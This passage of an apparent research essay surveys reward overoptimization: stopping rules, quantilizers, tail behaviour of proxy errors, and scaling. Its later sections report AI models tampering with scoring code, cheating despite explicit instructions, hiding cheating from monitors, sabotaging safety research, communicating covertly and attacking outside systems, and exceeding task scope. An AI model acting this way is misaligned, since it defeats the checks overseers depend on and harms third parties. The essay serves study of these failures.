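Researchers could also combine the two kinds of experiment to connect the overoptimization curves to motives. They could take policies from before and after the peak in true reward and give them contrasting beliefs about what the reward model prefers. If the policies past the peak changed their exploits to match those beliefs, pursuit of the score would be contributing to the decline. If they kept padding their answers whatever they believed, habit would be the better explanation.

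Even a negative result wouldn't rule out edge instantiation. A commenter on *Physics of RL* imagines a developer who rewards a powerful agent according to a user's heart rate, sleep and step count. An agent that sought reward itself would seize control of its reward signal, but one that had come to value the measurements might force the user into endless cardio training. That second agent would have made the proxy its own goal and pushed it to an extreme. Contrasting beliefs about the grader wouldn't expose it, because it doesn't care what the grader prefers.

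## Whether optimization can be stopped in time

The softening view depends on a smooth peak in the true reward, where stopping slightly too early or too late lowers that reward only slightly. Developers can't see the peak in the proxy score, which keeps rising past it. The first disagreement between the views is therefore whether developers can stop near the peak without seeing the true reward.

Developers can measure the true reward now and then by having people judge samples. If individual judgments have a standard deviation of 1, about 770 judgments at each of two checkpoints will give the change in the average to within 0.1, with 95% confidence. This method fails when people can't tell good answers from bad ones, or when a harm is too rare to appear in the sample.

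Earlier results don't establish when to stop optimizing. Developers still have to choose the strength of a KL penalty or the size of a KL budget, and Goldilocks' Law doesn't identify a safe amount of optimization.

### Proxies that are safe under any pressure

Optimization wouldn't have to be stopped in time if raising the proxy could never lower the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call such a proxy unhackable in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A proxy is hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward.

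Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. If it rewards the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable even though it omits the kitchen, because the kitchen is worth no more than either room the proxy rewards.

The second proxy loses this property if the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time averages 1.5 points of true reward and 0.5 on the proxy. If it stops cleaning the kitchen and cleans the attic 60% of the time, the proxy rises to 0.6 and the true reward falls to 0.6.

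Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. When a policy's probabilities can vary freely, a proxy that distinguishes between policies is unhackable only if it ranks all of them as the true reward does. This still holds when only policies close to the proxy's maximum are considered. For a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist, but training a language model adjusts probabilities continuously instead of choosing from a list.

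The definition is strict, because a proxy counts as hackable if it ranks just one pair of policies in the wrong order, even if no training run would move from one to the other. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 0, 1 and 10 and proxy scores of 0, 9 and 10. Replacing an even mix of the best and worst answers with the middle one raises the average proxy score from 5 to 9 and lowers the average true reward from 5 to 1. But neither best-of-n nor RLHF with a KL penalty would do this. Both shift probability toward higher-scoring answers, which here are also better, so more optimization always raises the true reward.

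Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. They conclude that developers who optimize a proxy must restrict the available policies or limit the optimization.

### Quantilizers

In 2015, Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer as a way to set such a limit in advance. A quantilizer starts with a distribution of actions that its designers trust, such as the actions a person would be likely to take. It ranks the actions by proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates the trusted distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer.

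Suppose actions can have a hidden cost that the proxy omits. Then

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the trusted distribution

A quantilizer discards all actions below the top fraction q and divides the remaining probabilities by q. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as before, so expected harm can grow by at most the same factor.

For example, suppose one answer in a million from the base policy does $10,000 of damage and the rest do none. The expected damage is one cent per answer. With q = 0.001, the bound is $10 per answer. The quantilizer reaches this bound if every damaging answer is in the top 0.1% by proxy score, because one selected answer in a thousand would then be damaging.

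Best-of-1,000 has the same bound, because it can make an answer at most 1,000 times as likely. If proxy scores follow a standard normal distribution, the quantilizer's choices average 3.37, compared with 3.24 for best-of-1,000. Taylor proved that no other method with the same cap on expected harm can do better than the quantilizer.

The bound gives a stopping rule if the hidden cost is the amount by which the proxy overrates an answer, or zero if the proxy underrates it. The true reward of best-of-n is then at least the average proxy score of the selected answers minus n times the average overestimate under the base policy. The table assumes normally distributed proxy scores and an average overestimate of 0.001.

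| Draws, n | Average proxy score | Largest possible overestimate | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.01 | 1.53 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.10 | 2.41 |
| 300 | 2.88 | 0.30 | 2.58 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.00 | 2.24 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 10.00 | −6.15 |

If the proxy's average overestimate were 0.001, a developer could stop at about 300 draws without judging any of the selected answers. But that is a very small overestimate. If the proxy's errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average overestimate would be 0.2, and the guarantee would be highest at three draws. In Coste and colleagues' tests, some ensembles had not declined after 12,500 draws. The guarantee is so cautious because it allows for the worst case, in which the most overrated answers are all at the top of the ranking.

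*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) identifies another condition, which is that any benefits the proxy omits must be limited in size. Without this limit, the trusted distribution could look safe because large hidden benefits offset large hidden harms, and selecting by proxy score might keep only the harms. Only pure imitation would then have a guaranteed minimum.

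Carey also trained quantilizers on human demonstrations of three simulated tasks. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward. An agent trained on that proxy by reinforcement learning leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers earned more true reward than agents trained this way on all three tasks. On the hopping task, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than pure imitation. On the other two, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, even in a pinball game that met the conditions for the guarantee.

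Quantilizers partly answer Yudkowsky's objection that a satisficing AI might build a maximizer. If people would almost never build one, a quantilizer that imitates them is unlikely to build one either. But MIRI notes that the method depends heavily on the trusted distribution and works poorly in repeated games. A quantilizer can make each action only a limited number of times more likely than it is under that distribution, and these limits multiply over a series of choices. An agent that used best-of-10 at each of 20 steps could make a particular sequence of steps up to 10^20 times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution.

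### Where the path turns

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) look for a warning in the proxy score itself. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The possible points fill a polytope, a flat-sided shape that usually has many more than three dimensions. Each reward function corresponds to the direction in which that reward rises fastest.

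If the proxy's direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, an optimizer that starts inside the polytope and follows the proxy raises both rewards at first. When it reaches a face of the polytope, it must turn and move along the face in a direction that still raises the proxy. If the new direction is more than 90 degrees from the true reward's, the true reward begins to fall.

In a small example, a policy chooses among three options, at first with equal probability. Option A has a true reward of 2 and a proxy score of 1, B has a true reward of 1 and a proxy score of 2, and C has 0 for both.

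| Stage | A | B | C | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Turn | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| End | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The fastest way to raise the proxy is to move probability from C to B, which also raises the true reward. Once C has no probability left, the optimizer can raise the proxy only by moving probability from A to B, and the true reward falls back to its starting value.

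Karwowski and colleagues tested small simulated environments, including grids and branching trees. They made each proxy by blending the true reward with an unrelated random one. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. This figure depends on how they generated the proxies, so it isn't an estimate of how often reward models fail. Still, the results confirm that optimizing an imperfect proxy, even strongly, often causes no decline in the true reward.

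Their stopping rule uses the fact that the proxy rises more slowly after each turn. Developers choose θ, the largest angle they think possible between the proxy and the true reward, and stop optimizing when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its steepest possible rate. In the example with three options, the angle is 60 degrees, so the threshold is 87%. After the turn, the proxy rises at 50% of its original rate, so the rule stops the optimizer at the true reward's peak. If the developers had wrongly assumed an angle of at most 25 degrees, the threshold would have been 42%, and the optimizer would have continued until the whole gain in true reward was lost.

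If the true angle is no larger than θ, the rule prevents any decline. It also gives the best worst-case result of any stopping point on the optimizer's path. In the experiments, it prevented every decline but gave up 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule stops as soon as any true reward within the angle could fall, even though most of the others would still rise. The losses were smaller when the proxy was closer to the true reward.

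Developers of language models would have to estimate the angle, perhaps by comparing proxy scores with expert judgments. They would also need to see the slowdown. Gao and colleagues' proxy scores kept rising roughly in proportion to the square root of KL while the gold scores fell, so there was no slowdown on that scale to give warning. Karwowski and colleagues measure distance differently, so nobody can infer from Gao and colleagues' curves how the Karwowski rule would have performed.

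### When very large errors are not rare enough

RLHF developers usually limit the KL divergence instead. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that whether this can work depends on how common very large errors are. It models the proxy as the true reward plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, and light-tailed otherwise.

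With heavy-tailed error, a policy can gain unlimited proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the base policy. It behaves like the base policy nearly all the time and very occasionally gives an answer with an enormous score. The invented example below compares two base policies. The probability of a proxy score above t is 1/t³ under the first, which is a heavy tail, and exp(−t) under the second, which is a light one. In each row, the optimized policy's answers score above t with probability 10/t, which raises the average proxy score by about 10 points or more.

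| Score t | Share of answers above t | KL in nats, heavy tail | KL in nats, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the light tail, the gain always requires a KL of about 10 nats, but the required KL shrinks toward zero as t grows if the tail is heavy. In the heavy-tailed case, if the policy gives the extreme answers slightly more weight than 10/t, the average proxy score grows without limit while the KL still goes to zero.

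In the last row, 99.999% of the answers come from the base policy's usual output, so the average true reward stays at about the base level, as long as the true reward is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. It wouldn't be a catastrophe on Marklund and colleagues' scale, because the policy is about as good as before, but all of the apparent improvement is false.

The theorem proves that such policies exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary KL penalty, the proxy score and the KL would more likely grow together, which might let the true reward grow too. They are more pessimistic about a fixed KL cap, because a policy that already earns very high proxy scores then gains more by making its exploits more extreme than by keeping its other answers good.

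Light-tailed error leads to the opposite result if it is also independent of the true reward. As the KL penalty weakens, the average true reward of the best policy rises without limit if the true reward has no maximum, so there is no peak at which optimization has to stop. Kwa and colleagues prove similar results for a method that accepts only answers above a proxy threshold, which is how a quantilizer works. As the threshold rises, heavy-tailed error brings the average true reward back to its base level, because a very high score most likely comes from a huge error in an ordinary answer.

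They illustrated this by simulating best-of-n with independent errors and up to 65,536 draws. When the errors were normally distributed, the true reward kept rising. With moderately heavy tails, it rose and then fell. The decline usually began between 100 and 1,000 draws, but they report that in one of the six combinations it began at around 100,000, about the limit of the simulation. With an extremely heavy-tailed error, the true reward never rose noticeably.

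Another experiment used PPO to train a language model with one billion parameters, adding a heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the" to its reward. The KL penalty was adjusted during training to target a small divergence. The model first wrote reasonable text with more uses of "the" than normal, then filled its answers with the word as the proxy score passed one billion. Capping the reward would have prevented this, but a cap can introduce its own errors when extreme outcomes matter, as they do for an AI that trades stocks.

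### Two reward models and a doubtful assumption

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from OpenAssistant and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model and used Starling to score 16,000 texts by Llama 2, a chat model from Meta. The OpenAssistant scores looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores for Llama 2's texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, but random tokens are a much less realistic base policy than Llama 2.

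Sampling rarely reaches the far end of a distribution, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly, using a method designed to find inputs that break a model's safeguards. They then considered a policy that gives the best sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama. This policy would be 13.35 nats from Llama, but its average score would be only about 0.02 points higher than Llama's.

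The paper reports a gain of 0.026, but one percent of the difference between the two scores it lists, 2.2377 and 0.3329, is 0.019. The reported figure would be right if Llama's average score were −0.3329 and the paper had omitted the minus sign. Either way, the exploit gains little for the KL it uses. If scores are normally distributed, a policy that used 13.35 nats to keep only its highest-scoring answers would gain nearly five standard deviations.

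These results suggest that the two models' errors are light-tailed, but the search covered a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. A stronger search might find larger errors, and other reward models might have heavier tails. The results also don't explain the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured, which shouldn't occur if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward.

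Kwa and colleagues think the errors are probably not independent. Answers that a reward model greatly overrates may have features, such as padding, that make them worse. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors while the open ones didn't.

Assumptions weaker than independence can also fail to keep the true reward improving. In one of the paper's examples, the true reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact for answers with a true reward below −1 or above 1, and has normal errors with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for the rest. The proxy is therefore unbiased at every level of quality and its errors are light-tailed, but the highest scores go almost entirely to mediocre answers, because only those can be overrated. As selection becomes stricter, the average true reward stops improving. The paper gives its limit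 as 0, but the limit is in fact 1, because a slightly better answer needs a slightly smaller error to reach the same score.

A developer who wants to rely on a KL limit therefore needs to know both how often large errors occur and how good the answers with those errors are. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked so far.

### Penalties that grow faster than KL

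In the last row of the heavy-tailed example, the extreme answers go from a probability of 10^−18 to 10^−5, a ten-trillion-fold increase. KL barely registers it, because it uses the logarithm of the increase and weights it by a tiny probability. The chi-squared divergence is far more sensitive to such changes. With p(y) and q(y) again standing for an answer's probability under the base and optimized policies, it is

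χ² = sum over all y of q(y)² / p(y) − 1

In that row, the KL is 0.0003 nats and χ² is about 100 million.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend penalizing χ². They assume that the proxy has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward over the situations and actions the base policy produces. They call a proxy hackable only if optimizing it leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy. By this definition, a policy has not hacked its reward if its true reward falls from a peak but stays above the base policy's.

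They prove that optimizing the proxy minus a χ² penalty gives a minimum improvement in the true reward, and that a stronger correlation permits a weaker penalty. A short calculation yields a bound of this kind. In units of standard deviations under the base policy, the proxy equals r times the true reward plus a remainder with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). Optimization can raise the average remainder by at most √((1 − r²) × χ²), so

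gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

If r is the cosine of an angle, √(1 − r²) is its sine. The bound is therefore positive as long as the proxy's gain per unit of distance, now measured by √χ², exceeds that sine. This condition closely resembles the rule by Karwowski and colleagues, except that it compares the policy with its starting point instead of checking each step.

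For best-of-n with normally distributed scores, the bound guarantees an improvement over the base policy if the correlation is above 0.21 for two draws, 0.67 for ten, 0.93 for 100 and 0.99 for 1,000. People can estimate the correlation by judging ordinary answers, without seeing any optimized ones. But a sample could miss a very rare, enormously overrated answer, and the estimate would then be too high.

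Laidlaw and colleagues tested their approach on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and RLHF. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was the average speed of vehicles and the true reward was based on total commuting time. In all four settings, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimizing it without a penalty lowered the true reward below the base policy's. Penalizing changes in how often a policy visits each situation worked better than penalizing changes in its actions alone, since a small change in actions can lead to very different situations. The χ² penalty was also less sensitive than the KL penalty to the choice of penalty strength.

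Developers can also try to repair the proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives conditions under which a proxy corrected with feedback is no longer hackable in this sense.

### Selecting answers pessimistically

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) ask how much any selection method could achieve with an imperfect reward model. They measure the reward model's mean squared error, ε², over the base policy's answers. They also define coverage, C, as the average factor by which a better policy raises the probabilities of the answers it gives, relative to the base policy. If good answers make up 1% of the base policy's output, a policy that gives only those answers, in the same proportions, has C = 100.

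They prove that, for any method, there is a case in which it falls short of the better policy by at least

¼ × √(C × ε²)

With C = 100 and a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the shortfall is 0.25. More draws can't remove it, because the reward model doesn't contain the missing information. The shortfall grows when good answers are rarer under the base policy.

Best-of-n can do as well as any method under strict conditions on coverage and with a suitable n, but Huang and colleagues prove that it gets worse once n passes some threshold. Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, draws answers from the base policy and accepts or rejects them so that the result approximates optimization with a χ² penalty. Under this penalty, the factor applied to an answer's probability grows in proportion to how far its score exceeds a cutoff, instead of exponentially as under a KL penalty, so a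 few enormous scores have much less influence.

In InferenceTimePessimism, the strength of the penalty sets the optimization pressure, whereas in best-of-n the pressure grows with the number of draws. Additional draws in InferenceTimePessimism only bring the selection closer to the intended distribution. In tests on the GSM8K school mathematics problems, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as n increased, while InferenceTimePessimism's accuracy didn't fall.

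This removes the danger of drawing too many answers, but developers still have to choose how strong to make the penalty. The right strength depends on how inaccurate the reward model is. If the penalty is too weak, the method can settle on a policy that is already past the peak.

### Testing a stopping point chosen in advance

These methods let developers stop without monitoring the true reward, if they can estimate the proxy's accuracy beforehand. To test whether they can, researchers could have people judge a sample of the base policy's answers and choose a stopping point from those judgments alone. They could then optimize well past that point while people continue to judge the answers.

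The softening view would have much stronger support if the chosen stopping points usually captured most of the possible gain, including for new proxies and tasks. If they usually came after the true reward had peaked, or so early that they missed most of the gain, developers would have to keep measuring the true reward during optimization. That would favor the confirmation view, especially for work that people can't judge reliably.

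Researchers would also need to use stronger methods than Kwa and colleagues did to search current reward models for extreme scores, and have people judge the answers with the largest errors. Light tails alone wouldn't be reassuring if those answers were consistently bad.

Such tests wouldn't resolve the concern in the third view about a base policy that already plans toward a dangerous goal. Every guarantee here is relative to the base policy, and even a quantilizer with q = 1 would reproduce its plans unchanged.

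## Whether the damage stays gradual as systems grow more capable

A stopping point that works for one system helps with the next only if the next one fails in a similar way. Gao and colleagues measured overoptimization in models that are weak by current standards, using a simulated judge and answers that nobody acted on. People who think the measurements soften the classical worry expect roughly similar curves from agents that write software and use the internet under real graders. Those who think the worry was confirmed expect a capable enough system to find something far worse than anything in the measurements.

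The true reward can decline smoothly as a system does more of the same thing. It can also fall all at once when the system switches to a different strategy. A switch needn't produce an extreme outcome in the classical sense, where the proxy is at or near its maximum and something people value is close to its worst level. The new strategy may be only a little worse than the old one.

### Sudden drops in simulated environments

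In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested how an agent's capability affects the damage from a flawed proxy. They used simulations of highway traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose control, along with the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxies, trained agents of different sizes on each by reinforcement learning, and scored the agents by the true reward. Depending on the environment, the largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

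As model size increased, the true reward fell under five of the nine proxies. Under four of those five, it fell abruptly at a certain size, a drop that Pan and colleagues call a phase transition.

In one of the four, an AI-controlled car has to join a highway from a ramp. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Smaller networks merged and slowed the other cars a little. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp so that the highway traffic didn't have to slow down, which left the car's passengers stranded. After setting aside ambiguous cases, one of the researchers labeled 7 of 23 policies for this task as problematic.

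An invented example shows how stopping a car can raise the proxy, average speed. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all 21 average 90 km/h. If it stays put, the other 20 average 100 km/h, and the average including the stopped car is 95 km/h. Over a 30-kilometer trip, the 20 other drivers save two minutes each, or 40 minutes in total. If the blocked car takes two hours instead of 20 minutes, it loses 100 minutes, so the average trip gets longer.

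The drop is sudden because a car either merges or doesn't. The proxy also rose quickly at these transitions. A developer who couldn't see the true reward might mistake that rise for a breakthrough. In another traffic test, giving the agent finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy stayed about the same.

Gao and colleagues found that larger policies overoptimized about as much as smaller ones, but only at equal distances from a pretrained starting point. Pan and colleagues' agents had no pretrained starting point to constrain them, and a larger network could learn a strategy that a smaller one never found.

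Most of the failures were far from catastrophic. In the pandemic simulation, larger agents imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. The true reward fell because it also included a political penalty for acting before people could see the danger, though some people would still prefer the early restrictions. In the glucose simulation, where the true reward declined gradually, larger agents reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin. At Pan and colleagues' prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, about 4,200 extra units would cost as much as one visit. In Riverraid, larger agents typically did better on both the proxy and true rewards.

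The merging car is the example that comes closest to edge instantiation. Its speed fell to zero, the lowest possible value, because it was only one of many cars included in the proxy.

### How a smooth average can hide a switch

Sudden changes on individual tasks can produce a smooth curve when averaged over many tasks. Suppose an agent works on 1,000 tasks. On each task it does honest work, worth 1, until its capability passes some threshold, and then it uses an exploit worth 0. If the thresholds are spread evenly between capability levels 0 and 10, the average falls in a straight line, to 0.8 at level 2 and 0.6 at level 4, although no task scores 0.8 or 0.6. If every threshold is at level 5, the average stays at 1 until capability passes that level and then drops to 0.

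The riddle in Gao and colleagues' paper fits the first pattern, because its selected answers changed abruptly while the average over many prompts changed smoothly. A smooth average may therefore mean only that different cases switch at different points. It helps predict how the next system will behave as long as the switches stay spread out. In the merging problem, the switches were not spread out, because the same network controlled the car in every run.

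Optimization pressure can also produce either kind of change. Suppose an exploit scores Δ points more than honest work. In RLHF with a KL penalty, raising the pressure λ multiplies the odds of the exploit by exp(Δ) for each unit of λ. Going from 10% of outputs to 90% multiplies the odds by 81, so

required increase in λ = ln 81 / Δ = 4.4 / Δ

λ has to rise by 8.8 when the gap is 0.5 points, so the change looks gradual, but by only 0.44 when the gap is 10 points. A chatbot's answer may gain only a fraction of a point from padding, while an agent that commits to one strategy for a long job could gain 0.1 points at each of 100 steps, or 10 in total. Longer tasks could therefore make switches sharper even if the grader's error at each step stayed the same size.

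Pan and colleagues found that averages can also make bad policies hard to detect. They compared each policy's actions with those of a smaller policy they trusted, using either the average difference over a run or the range of the differences. They then calculated how often each detector rated a problematic policy as more unusual than an acceptable one, where guessing gives 50%. On the merging problem, detectors based on the average scored 53% to 55%, while one based on the range scored 71%. In the pandemic simulation, the range scored 88% and the average at most 60%. But when the proxy measured speed only near the ramp, the average did better, with 75% compared with 57% for the range. Every detector they tested came close to guessing on at least one problem.

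### Feedback from real users

OpenAI's withdrawal of a flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025 is a case with real users instead of a simulated judge. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. Together with other changes, this weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In some cases, the model's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse.

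OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. A hypothetical example shows how changes that are harmless alone can cause harm together. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.3 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.4 and 0.9. The flattering answer scores higher overall once user approval has more than half of the total weight. If that weight starts at 10% and three changes each add 15 percentage points, any one change alone leaves the honest answer ahead, 0.83 to 0.53. All three together raise it to 55%, and the flattering answer scores higher, 0.68 to 0.62.

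The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests of behavior, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried it also seemed to like it, but that trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that had helped cause the problem. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the other results were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

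OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, recognized the problem by Sunday and on Monday began a rollback that took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behavioral problems even when user trials look good.

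The failure was an exaggerated form of the flattery chatbots already produced, not an extreme outcome. It reached users suddenly because OpenAI releases updates in steps, so the suddenness doesn't show whether the flattery had built up gradually in training. The update also involved no large increase in capability. OpenAI could reverse the damage within days, which supports the softening view. But the view has a weakness, because OpenAI did not notice the decline in true quality until after release.

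*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review published by MIRI, describes a later case in which several versions of ChatGPT came to mention goblins and gremlins too often. OpenAI had built a reward model to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality, and it happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. OpenAI then trained new models on outputs from the resulting ones, which strengthened the tendency. The result was odd in the way the classical argument predicts, but harmless.

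### Capable models that cheat on tests

Wang and colleagues expect exploits to change in kind as models become more capable. In their sequence, models first exploit surface features such as padding and flattery, then learn to fabricate reasoning, to manipulate the judge, and finally to tamper with tests, logs and tools. These changes would be abrupt rather than gradual. However, the sequence classifies published cases and doesn't establish how capable a model must be to reach each stage.

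By 2025 there were examples of the last stage. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports tests of o3 and other models by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. On some tasks, o3 altered or bypassed the code that scored its work, or looked for a stored copy of the answer. It did so in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a set of mostly software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, cheating was more than 43 times as common, which implies a rate of at least 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run.

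METR offers several possible reasons for the difference. On RE-Bench the model could see the whole scoring function, which made it easier to bypass and may have given the model the idea of doing so. The tasks may also have been harder than those in HCAST. The overall cheating rate depends heavily on the mix of tasks. If 3% of a developer's work resembled RE-Bench and the rest resembled HCAST, about 1.6% of runs would involve cheating. If half of it resembled RE-Bench, the figure would be about 15%, even though the model had not changed.

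The true rates may be higher. METR checked its two detection methods, a search for suspiciously high scores and an AI monitor, on runs by another model. Together, the methods found five cases, but the score search missed two of them and the monitor missed one.

Misunderstanding can't explain all of this cheating. METR showed o3 one of its own plans and asked ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. METR then added instructions to a task on which o3 often cheated and ran each version 20 times.

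| Added instruction | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Don't cheat | 80% |
| Don't reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because scientists will use the result in Alzheimer's research | 70% |

With so few runs, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. But none of the instructions came close to stopping the cheating. Barnett emphasized a model's ability to recognize what people want, but that ability did not prevent it from doing something else here.

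Within a single run, this looks abrupt, since the model either works on the task or tries to exploit the scoring. The outcome isn't extreme, though, and METR called the behavior fairly benign because the exploits were obvious and the resulting programs usually failed in ways people could easily notice.

Cheating on an ordinary task is hard to distinguish from honest ingenuity. ImpossibleBench, by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, avoids this difficulty by using programming problems with faulty tests that a model can pass only by breaking the rules, so every pass counts as cheating. Rogero reports that more capable models generally cheated more on it, except for Anthropic's Claude models. A study by Cursor, which makes a coding tool, also found more cheating in more capable models, except in OpenAI's GPT models. On another benchmark, SpecBench, more capable models cheated less.

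These results don't fit a single curve of cheating against capability, perhaps because a more capable model has less need to cheat on tasks it can do honestly. Its cheating rate may therefore fall on familiar tests and rise again on harder ones. Rogero cites research by Kunvar Thaman in which models that didn't cheat on standard tasks sometimes cheated on harder versions.

### Repairs and escalation

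Several of these cases resemble the nearest unblocked strategy that Arbital described. When researchers on Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain actions on GitHub, their agents tried to get around the block with other commands. METR warns that penalizing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating may teach it to cheat less visibly, which OpenAI researchers had already observed in training. METR suggests using the monitor to find exploits and then fixing the scoring code, without penalizing the model.

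Learning to cheat can also change behavior that the score doesn't measure. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that learned to reward hack during reinforcement learning. According to Rogero's summary, these models became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Training with human feedback removed the bad behavior from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

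Inoculation prompting worked better. During training, developers tell the model that reward hacking is allowed, so that exploiting a flaw no longer means disobeying instructions. Researchers don't fully understand why this helps. Later work also found that misalignment can remain hidden until something in the context triggers it.

An overoptimization curve for coding would not have revealed these changes, because it tracks only the proxy score and the quality of the code, and neither measures sabotage. The model seems to have generalized from one kind of misconduct to others, whereas in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's analysis the damage follows from maximizing the score. The partial success of human feedback does match the classical prediction that repairs will seem to work, since a developer who tested only conversations would have found little wrong.

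The most serious example in Rogero's review happened in July 2026, when OpenAI models attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, and of several other victims, apparently to cheat on tests. For more than two months beforehand, the models had exploited an internal OpenAI software system, first to exchange messages and later to gain administrative control. OpenAI discovered this when the system crashed. It removed the models' access, patched the flaws and continued training. Within days the models found another way to communicate through the same system, and the attacks followed soon after.

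In another case, the UK AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, and the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic uses in its generally available models were off. Scoring each run 1 if the model stayed within its task and 0 if it didn't gives an average of 0.79, regardless of how much harm the nine runs caused.

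These incidents come closer to the classical story than any other evidence from language models. The models pursued a narrow objective that did not penalize harm to outsiders. At OpenAI, after one route was blocked, the models found another. Yet the models were far from pushing anything people value to its worst possible level. The incidents are better described as switches to much more harmful strategies, and they don't show whether even more capable systems would go further.

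### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents increasingly work in groups, where one agent's behavior can affect the others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test, much as in ImpossibleBench, and was told not to cheat. It could submit correct code that failed the test, report the fault, or cheat to pass.

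Agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Cheating rose to 30 of 68 single agents when they were given that sentence and fell to 4 of 68 team agents when they were not.

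The teams also shared a record of earlier submissions. The table shows the share of agents that cheated, by the number of accepted cheats in that record.

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Most of the increase came from the first example. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. If something never happens in n independent trials, its true rate is probably below 3/n (with 95% confidence), or about 3.6% for 84 trials. The result is encouraging but doesn't rule out occasional cheating.

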